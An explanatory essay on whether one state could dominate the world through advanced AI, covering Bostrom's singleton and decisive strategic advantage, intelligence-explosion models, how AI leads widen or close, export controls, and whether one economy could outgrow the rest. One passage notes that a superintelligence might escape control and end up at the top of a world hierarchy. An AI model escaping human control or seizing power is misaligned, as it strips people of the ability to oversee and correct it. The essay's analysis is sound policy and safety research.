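# Could One State Dominate the World Through Advanced AI and Human Enhancement?

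## What it would mean for one state to dominate the world

A state would dominate the world if it could get its way against all the others, even if they joined forces. No state has ever been able to do this. Even the British Empire, the largest in history, covered only about a quarter of the world's land and always had serious rivals. Some writers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change that. In their view, the first country to build machines that outdo people at nearly all mental work could use them to speed up its research, industry and weapons programmes until no coalition could resist it. A related idea is that the same country might also use biological means to raise the abilities of its soldiers, scientists and officials, adding to the lead its machines gave it.

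The idea has moved from philosophy into government. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Nobody has built superintelligence. A few writers hold that AGI already exists, which depends largely on how strictly one reads the definition. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short if there is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating.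 Human enhancement means raising human abilities above their usual level with drugs, devices, embryo selection or genetic changes.

### Bostrom's two terms

Much of the vocabulary on this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

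The definition of a singleton includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code that spreads everywhere and is enforced by the people who hold it. A singleton can leave its inhabitants free to pursue quite different aims, as a liberal state does. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. That is a much weaker claim than that one state will conquer the rest, since a voluntary union would also make it true.

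Bostrom saw reasons to want a singleton, chiefly that it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that separate states cannot. When a single state goes bad today, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries provide a model for reform. Bostrom noted that these remedies would be missing under a bad singleton, because no country would be outside its control.

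In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he was asking whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. He split this into whether a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton, the world order that may result. A state could have the capacity to dominate and decline to use it, and Bostrom gave reasons why human leaders in particular might.

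"Complete world domination" is still vague, and later writers have defined it more precisely, in different ways. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, requires an actor to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires an actor to have the ability, and a plausible political will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes an actor that can get the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

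These definitions differ. A state that could and would shut down every foreign AI laboratory passes pimpale's test even if it leaves foreign courts, schools and taxes alone, but it may well fail the test in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Takahashi's definition is so strict that one missile submarine the leader could not find would keep the leader from meeting it. pimpale's definition also requires the will to act, on the ground that a weapon nobody would ever use can hardly count as an advantage. Bostrom separates ability from will, which seems better here because evidence about what a technology can do is very different from evidence about what a government would dare to do.

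### Strength, destruction, compulsion, government

Arguments about AI and world power often slide between four outcomes.

A state can simply be the strongest. The United States has been the strongest for decades, yet much weaker countries regularly refuse what it asks.

A state may be able to destroy another without being able to control it. North Korea could kill a great many people in Seoul, but it has no say in South Korea's taxes or elections. If it attacked, it would have even less to govern, and it would probably not survive the retaliation. The short entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, makes the general point that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

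A state may be able to compel others, meaning that it can make them do or stop doing a particular thing. This works only if the threat is believable, the demand is clear, and the victim prefers to give in. Compulsion does not always involve a war. In an example from pimpale, a treaty creates one joint AI project and punishes defectors severely, which would give the project's leaders a decisive strategic advantage without any fighting.

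Finally, a state can govern others, deciding their laws, borders and budgets year after year. That takes officials, police and a steady supply of information, or machines that do the same work.

A decisive strategic advantage falls between compelling and governing. The holder must be able to compel everyone at once on anything that affects its supremacy. A singleton must also do some governing, though perhaps not much. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that enforced a few background conditions and that people would hardly notice in daily life. Evidence for one of the four outcomes is therefore weak evidence for the next. A forecast that one country would soon produce half of the world's output would show that the country was the strongest, but it would take much more argument to show that it would rule.

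### The chain of conditions

The case that AI could make one state dominant depends on six conditions:

1. The leading state's technical lead lasts long enough for the state to use it.
2. The lead turns into economic or military strength.
3. The leader can neutralise nuclear retaliation, or can get what it wants in a way that makes retaliation irrelevant.
4. Rivals fail to stop the leader in time.
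5. The leader chooses to use its advantage.
6. The leader keeps the control it has gained.

A temporary lead could be enough for one state to dominate the world. Takahashi assumes that imbalances of power normally even out, but he allows for an exception. If a state's temporary advantage is nearly decisive, the state may be able to make it fully decisive before others catch up. An advantage that began as an accident of timing would then become permanent. Whether this happens depends on how long the lead lasts compared with how long it takes to make it decisive.

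That conversion can take several forms, and the leader needs only one that works. New weapons are the obvious form, but economic growth might also work, without conquest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that explosive growth could widen the differences between countries' growth rates and shorten the time one country needs to outgrow another. A country at the frontier might then use its temporary influence to write international rules in its favour, or file patents on an enormous scale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other possible forms as open questions, including cyberattack and persuasion effective enough to make force unnecessary.

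The nuclear condition concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Deterrence works because an attacker expects unacceptable damage in return. According to Pimpale, this requires leaders who are able and willing to order retaliation, weapons that survive to deliver it, and damage that the attacker wants to avoid. An attacker who could reliably remove any one of these would no longer be deterred, for instance by destroying every missile and submarine or by building a defence that stops the weapons that survive.

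A state could probably become economically dominant without provoking a nuclear attack, since countries don't launch missiles because a neighbour has grown rich. Growth alone might make it overwhelmingly strong and let it compel other countries to do a good deal. But even a poor country with a working nuclear arsenal can refuse foreign rule, so governing a nuclear-armed people against their will would probably still require overcoming their nuclear deterrent.

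The other conditions are necessary whichever route the leading state takes. It must withstand its rivals, who can steal technology, sabotage data centres, form alliances or start a war. It must also choose to dominate. Its economy can outgrow the rest of the world's without anyone having decided on domination, but someone has to decide to use that economic power to command other states.

The "leader" that keeps control could be a state, an organisation or a few people. Power concentration occurs when a few people or one organisation gain control over a state or the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an extreme case in which almost all global power could end up with a single country, a single company or even one person. How long control lasts also matters. Lock-in occurs when institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. A state that ruled the world for fifteen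 years and then fell apart would have met the first five conditions without producing lock-in.

All six assume that people control the AI. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with superintelligence might turn international anarchy into a hierarchy, but that the AI may end up at the top if it escapes control. The AI, rather than any state, would then dominate the world.

### Multiplying the odds

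Suppose each of the six conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. It falls to about 12 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance, and to less than 2 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of scenarios with many steps because they judge them by how plausible each step sounds.

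Multiplying the chances of each step gives the chance that they all happen only if the steps are independent. In general, the chance of A and B together equals the chance of A times the chance of B *given that A has happened*. Steps that share a cause can be much more likely to occur together than multiplying their separate chances suggests.

The speed of AI progress is the clearest shared cause of the six conditions. In a simple example, two worlds are equally likely. In the fast world, an intelligence explosion puts one country years ahead, and each condition has a 95 per cent chance. In the slow world, several countries advance side by side, and each condition has a 45 per cent chance. Someone who doesn't know which world is real will give each condition a 70 per cent chance, multiply, and get 12 per cent. The true chance that all six hold is the average of 0.95 to the sixth power (about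 74 per cent) and 0.45 to the sixth power (under 1 per cent), or about 37 per cent. That is about three times as high, even though each condition on its own still has a 70 per cent chance.

The same AI progress that gives a state a large lead can also make its rivals more likely to act against it. Rendall and colleagues think that states would be especially ready to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

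Having more than one possible route raises the overall probability. If a military route and an economic route each had an independent 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 36 per cent. The number of steps also affects the result, and it is partly arbitrary. Anyone can split six conditions into twelve, give each an 80 per cent chance, and lower the estimate to 7 per cent without any new evidence. All these figures are illustrations. A serious estimate would need the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones have been met.

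### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief in a winner-takes-all race the dominance doctrine. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written more hopefully that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that sole possession of superintelligence might give a state overwhelming power, but they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came near it. People who agree that AI could let one state dominate can therefore still disagree about whether a state should try.

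The doubters dispute different conditions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that any lead will last, because AI spreads through several channels at once. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a lead of realistic size would be enough. They argue that very advanced AI might well give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with only today's systems, but none over a country one step behind. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad camp that expects AI to replace much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

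The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised an older objection in a contribution to Grace's discussion of Bostrom's chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does less research than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong argument against a laboratory taking over the world, but it is much weaker against a large state. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would need only to roughly triple it to match all the others combined, if their output stayed the same.

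Nobody can test most of these claims in advance, but governments may act on them anyway. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a state that feared it would not survive a rival's decisive advantage might consider it worth risking nuclear war to keep the rival from gaining one, whether or not the rival could actually do so.

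## How a lead in AI could widen or disappear

People usually describe a lead in AI as a length of time, saying that one country's best models are so many months ahead of another's. What those months are worth depends on how much AI improves in them. If some quantity doubles every d months, and the follower travels the same path L months later, the leader has

2^(L/d)

times as much of it as the follower. A four-month lead is a factor of 2 when the quantity doubles every four months and a factor of 16 when it doubles every month. Even if the follower cut its delay to two months, it would face a factor of 4 at the faster pace, which is worse than where it began.

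A lead in AI is often measured in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year, so it doubles in a little over three months. At that pace, a developer with a four-month lead has about 2.4 times as much effective compute as its rival.

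This ratio doesn't measure military power, and it needs care even as a measure of AI ability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the figures in Cunningham and colleagues imply that 16 times the effective compute is worth about 18 points. That is slightly more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8. The difference is big for a programmer but means little to an army until somebody has turned it into designs, factories, weapons and trained units. Even then the stronger side may not get its way.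 Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

The argument for domination relies heavily on the doubling time falling. *Against racing to AGI* describes how advocates of racing use the intelligence explosion to make this argument. They think a decisive advantage is close once AI can greatly speed up AI research.

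AI progress could speed up if AI systems take over some of the work of AI research. They could find better algorithms, so that the same chips could run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, who would then find the next improvement sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could outdo people at designing machines. An explosion may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and because human and AI researchers both need chips for their experiments.

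Ord sets out a standard model of the first problem. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Then the speed at which A rises is proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much additional researchers contribute once they start duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement more than offsets the added difficulty of the next and growth accelerates; if λ is smaller, growth slows. The ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

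The best-known empirical case for an explosion is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which puts the ratio of the two rates above one. They also expect that, soon after AI can do the whole job of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Much more advanced systems might then follow within months, without any new chips.

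In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill add two slower loops, in which AI designs better chips and AI-run industry builds more of them. A software explosion could happen inside one company's data centres, and would favour whoever had the best models and plenty of chips when it began. Loops that depend on chip factories take longer and need machinery and materials from many countries, which gives those countries time and bargaining power.

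Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the size of a software explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ran a model repeatedly, drawing values for three uncertain quantities from wide ranges: the initial speed-up, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of software. In about 60 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years of progress did. One reader objected that the formal presentation could make people mistake crude guesses for evidence. The objection is fair, because the percentages mostly reflect the ranges the researchers chose.

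### Harder ideas and scarce chips

Rendall and colleagues count the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest opposing pieces. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, that physical resources run out, and that large increases in computing power have tended to bring only modest gains in performance. Chips are his best example of the first point, since keeping chip density doubling at the old rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

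People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept the example of the chip industry. That industry had to recruit its extra researchers from a slowly growing human population, whereas an automated laboratory would use its own discoveries to create more researchers. The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would stop the explosion only if it grew faster than the workforce. Bottlenecks are a stronger objection, because a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips on which to test their ideas.

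Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines how a limited supply of chips could slow AI progress, using a formula that economists apply to inputs that can only partly replace each other. The parameter ρ measures how well researchers can substitute for chips, and the further it is below zero, the less well they can. If the two inputs have equal weight and the number of chips is fixed, even infinitely many researchers can't speed up progress by more than a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|). That limit is 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 4 for ρ = −0.5.

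How much a lead matters depends heavily on which of those two ceilings is right. If software efficiency normally triples every year, speeding up progress 4 times would turn a four-month lead into about a 4-fold advantage in efficiency. Speeding it up 32 times would make the advantage more than 100,000-fold, if that pace lasted the full four months.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates it from the spending of leading AI companies. In one version of the estimate, researchers and chips are good substitutes, but in a version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are hardly substitutes at all. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power an experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can support more experiments over time. This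 has happened in the past, though companies have tended to use the freed computing power to run bigger experiments. Whitfill and Anson Ho argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the experts disagree wildly and that new data would help more than new models. A company could, for example, give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. That would be expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more they would get done with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

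### Has it started?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to check. In their model, AI progress accelerates without any outside help if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

1. the return to research, meaning the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 per cent rise in research effort;
2. the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index;
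3. the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

They put the first at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and the third at about 6.5. The threshold for the second is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimated the second by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's own engineers reported in 2026 over the 16 points gained since February 2025, when they assume the benefit was close to nothing. This gives about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold.

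The engineers probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure may be even lower, but it is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

This result conflicts with Eth and Davidson's less than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated laboratories have passed the threshold, whereas Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI did all the research. With full automation and enough chips, the outcome depends on whether the return to research is above one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is almost exactly one, so a small error would determine whether the forecast is for explosive progress or for progress that peters out.

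A rival government would also find it hard to tell from outside whether AI self-improvement had begun to run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the process like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is greater than one when each round of improvement sets off a larger round. The number can pass one before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as heavy spending on chips, while the number stays below one. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will run away, because later developments can undo earlier ones.

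### The gap can open and then close

Economists' models of an intelligence explosion often have AI ability rising to infinity by a definite date. Ord's main finding is that this is much harder to achieve than the equations suggest. Improvement comes in rounds, and if each round takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain from each round. Some rounds are short, since an AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

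Ord therefore thinks it plausible that progress will speed up from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a time, and then level off as it nears some limit of data, hardware or software.

Suppose the follower goes through the same phases as the leader, L months later. The ratio between the two grows as the leader speeds up and is largest while both are moving at machine pace. The follower then catches up as the leader levels off. It reaches the ceiling about L months after the leader does, which ends the leader's advantage in software. The leader would have only until then to make its lead decisive.

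Even a lead of a few months could be dangerous. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, even without an intelligence explosion, would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year. A rival six months behind would then lack five years of ordinary progress. He expects self-improvement to widen the gap with a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

The gap might also widen only in some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely, at least in the near term, to be confined to tasks a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. A state could then be years ahead in software but only a few months ahead in everything else.

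### How followers catch up

The calculation so far assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but in practice the follower learns a great deal in several ways.

Competitors can catch up most simply by reading published research. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, releasing a product shows competitors what is possible, which helps them avoid unproductive approaches. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper describing how it had built the model.

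DeepSeek also released R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it does. Anyone with enough chips can run and modify an open-weight model like this. Developers who are behind can therefore use the best model their competitors have released without paying to train it, though the companies furthest ahead usually keep their best models closed.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The method is cheap, but it mostly copies skills that show in the answers. It also depends on the leader selling access, so to stop it completely a leader would have to keep its best models to itself and give up the income.

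Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some steal secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. The theft of a model's weights would be even more serious. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

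During a period of very fast progress, stealing models would cancel a lead completely only if the thefts continued or happened close to the time when the leader's progress levelled off. The thief would match the leader on the day of a theft, but would then have to improve the stolen model with its own chips and researchers. If the leader's effective compute doubled every month and the thief made no progress of its own, the thief would be behind by a factor of 16 after four months.

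### How large the gaps have been

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

At the growth rates given earlier, a seven-month lead is equivalent to a four- to fivefold difference in effective compute. That is a real lead, but much smaller than the ones that writers on decisive advantage have in mind. These estimates could also be too high or too low. They compare released models, and a company may be using a better one internally. A distilled model can also score well on tests but do worse at unfamiliar work, which would make the follower look closer than it is.

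### What export controls do

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Such controls target computing hardware, which is harder to copy than any other part of a lead in AI because a data centre needs hundreds of thousands of physical chips, whereas ideas can be sent by e-mail.

Reversing the formula from the beginning of the section gives a rough estimate of the effect of a chip shortage. A follower with the leader's algorithms but a quarter of its chips is two doublings behind, or eight months if effective compute doubles every four months. The shortage may also make the algorithms it copies less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms add nothing until the developer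 has enough computing power to exploit them.

Controls on chips would matter most during an intelligence explosion, when chips would run both the automated researchers and their experiments. A country with a quarter as many chips as its rival could run only a quarter as many researchers of the same quality, with a quarter of the total capacity for experiments. If the feedback loop of AI improving AI is close to the threshold at which progress keeps accelerating, this handicap could decide which country gets through the fast phase first.

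So far, Chinese companies have mostly stayed within a year of the frontier despite US export controls on chips, though nobody knows how close they would have been without them. They have stockpiled chips, rented computing power abroad and bought smuggled hardware, and the controls have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which is far more capable than the chips previously allowed. Controls work slowly because they limit the supply of new chips, not the use of existing ones, so relaxing them every year or two makes them much less effective.

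### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, has argued since 2019 that one project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump, which many people assume is necessary. He thinks that over the past century or so, a lead of about 20 years in military technology has been close to decisive. If progress everywhere sped up smoothly until it was 100 times as fast as before, a six-month lead would contain 50 years of progress at the old rate. That is more than 20 years, and also more than the 40 years that a more cautious reader might require.

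The argument works only if the time between leader and follower doesn't shrink as progress accelerates. If progress and copying both became 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would fall to about two days, and the gap in capability would be the same as before.

Kokotajlo gives two reasons why copying would lag. First, people spy, gossip and take apart foreign products at human speed, however fast the leader's machines work. Second, secrets would be much harder to obtain once AIs had replaced the human researchers. Very few people would know the important ones, foreign agents could not get jobs on the research team, and the leader's AIs could defend its computers against attackers with weaker AIs.

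Davidson accepts that human spying would decline, but he doubts that it was ever the main way technology spreads. Companies reveal more by selling products and publishing results, and they would have strong reasons to keep selling, because advanced AI is worth most when combined with workers and factories all over the world. The followers would also have their own AI. Copying starts with clues, such as a finished product to examine, so Davidson sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation.

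Kokotajlo argues that the followers' AI would be six months out of date. He estimates that in a very fast intelligence explosion, the leader could be doing research about 100 times as fast as a rival six months behind, and the rival would finish copying each product only after it was obsolete. Davidson largely concedes this for an explosion that fast. He estimates that a six-month lead might then mean a million times as much effective compute, roughly like having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much cleverer. But to grow a millionfold in six months, effective compute would have to double every nine days. Recent growth implies a doubling time of about three months, which would give less than a fourfold increase over the same period.

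Kokotajlo seems right that a decisive lead needs no sudden jump, though it does need progress far faster than anything seen so far. Davidson points out that once the software explosion slows down, other countries will have AI about as good as the leader's. They may still catch up if building the new factories and machines then takes many more years. Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap, so that a leader six months ahead in software would already have much of the new industry by the time its rivals had comparable AI.

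## Whether one economy could outgrow all the others

A country might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, by growing faster than all the others for long enough. Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case for this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he calls the case speculative and tentative. He considers only what the economics would allow if other countries didn't use force to stop the leader.

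Ordinary growth would never let one economy outgrow all the others. Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew at the same rate, it would still be about eight times the size in a century.

Davidson therefore considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. He gives each country the path

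Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. On this path an economy's growth rate is always k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.001, an economy of 30 starts out growing at 3 per cent a period and an economy of 20 at 2 per cent.

| Period | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
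| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

Most of the gap opens at the end. For 20 periods the larger economy does well but not astonishingly well. By period 30 it is six times the size of the other, and three periods later it produces 98 per cent of their combined output. Shortly after that, the equation gives it infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only a stretch of growth that ends at some limit. The leader would have to pull away before reaching that limit.

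A larger economy could grow faster if it used its extra output to add workers. Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that growth sped up over the past 10,000 years because extra output supported more people, who produced more output and ideas. That loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AGI and robots could restore the loop by letting a country turn output directly into more labour.

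Making more machine workers isn't enough by itself for one economy to outgrow the others. If machines copy themselves at a constant rate, output doubles in a constant time, and two countries growing at the same rate keep the same ratio of output. For the growth rate to keep rising, the machines must also get better, so the argument depends on AI doing research as well as other work.

### More than half of the world's output

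The equation assumes that each country grows entirely from its own resources, but countries trade, and Davidson accepts that this changes the result. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the largest trading bloc, rather than the largest country, outgrows the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If everyone had the same AI and the United States stopped trading while the other countries continued to trade with each other, their combined economy would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

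The United States produces a quarter of world output, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise that to more than half. He compares it with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. Multiplying a quarter by eight would give more than 100 per cent, but the figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output.

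The comparison shows that a technological leader can gain a lot of ground on the rest of the world, but it is weaker evidence that a leader can pass half of world output. Britain began with a tiny share and produced only about a tenth of the world's output at its height. Its rise took generations, and in that time other countries bought its machines, hired its engineers and built their own railways. The United States overtook it before the end of the nineteenth century. But to reach half, the United States would need only a threefold rise in the ratio of its output to everyone else's, not an eightfold one.

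An alliance could outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a single state could. According to Davidson, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But if they outgrew the rest together, the winner would be a bloc of several states rather than one dominant state.

A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign suppliers. No country makes advanced chips by itself, and if the United States cut off trade, it would have to work out for itself what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output to a third everywhere. In that case, the leader would keep its share of a much smaller world economy and still be on course to outgrow the others. He thinks it more likely that the leader would separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal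 that still let it outgrow the others.

A threefold fall in output would be more than twice as deep as the Great Depression in America. Recovering from it would take about 1.6 doublings, which is nearly 50 years at today's pace but less than two if the economy doubled every year. So the loss from breaking with suppliers would be ruinous before fast growth begins and fairly small once it is under way. Davidson's assumption that everyone would lose equally is doubtful, since the loss depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace. If the leader had the AI and others had the machines that make chips, the leader might lose more.

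### Catch-up growth

Countries behind the frontier can grow faster than the leader because they can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan, South Korea and China all did so in the twentieth century. Catching up isn't automatic. In Davidson's figures, India's income per person is still only about a seventh of America's. But the countries that a would-be dominant state has most reason to worry about, such as China, Japan and Germany, have mostly shown already that they can catch up.

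Davidson finds this objection fairly convincing, and he is least certain on this point. A government can try to keep software secret, but it could hardly stop a foreign power from getting a single new robot and taking it apart.

The leader's own companies would also take the technology abroad. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI instructs workers in Germany on how to use German factories to build better robots. American companies would have good reason to do this because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. If several American companies competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

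Kokotajlo argues that people copy at human speed, however fast the leader invents. That argument is much weaker in this case, because the American supplier would send the instructions to Germany at machine speed and nobody there would have to copy anything.

The American government could forbid such sales. That would make the country poorer but give it a larger share of the future world economy, and few voters or companies have ever asked for that trade-off. Chinese AI companies might also sell to the customers American companies had to give up. Davidson thinks a government would forbid the sales only if it were unusually united, for instance after a coup, or if an alliance set out to keep AI from authoritarian states by extending today's export controls. Companies might also be able to keep the gains at home by buying up foreign factories or telling their AI not to help foreigners copy the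 technology. Davidson leaves open whether either would work.

He concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. This makes economic dominance much less innocent than it sounds. The country might not have to attack anyone, but it would have to refuse to sell its best products to most of the world for years, and other governments would understand that it was doing so to outgrow them.

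### Allies who might be next

Davidson's last objection is that the partners in a dominant bloc could later exclude one another. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If people foresee this, many may refuse to take the first step.

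He gives several reasons why they might take it anyway. People stage coups even though a coup makes the next one more likely. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold the bloc together. AI might let its members make promises they could not later break. A single country does not have this problem, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

The last reason is convincing, but it helps only a country that produces more than half of world output on its own. The United States today could most easily pass half by joining with its allies, but they would have to worry about being left behind next. They would want guarantees, such as their own copies of the best AI, which would make it harder for any one member of the alliance to dominate.

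### Building the robots and factories

Everything so far assumes that an economy could grow extremely fast, which would take robots and factories as well as software. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss this kind of growth as an "industrial explosion" with three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without human labour, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They consider a case for the physical economy eventually doubling every week.

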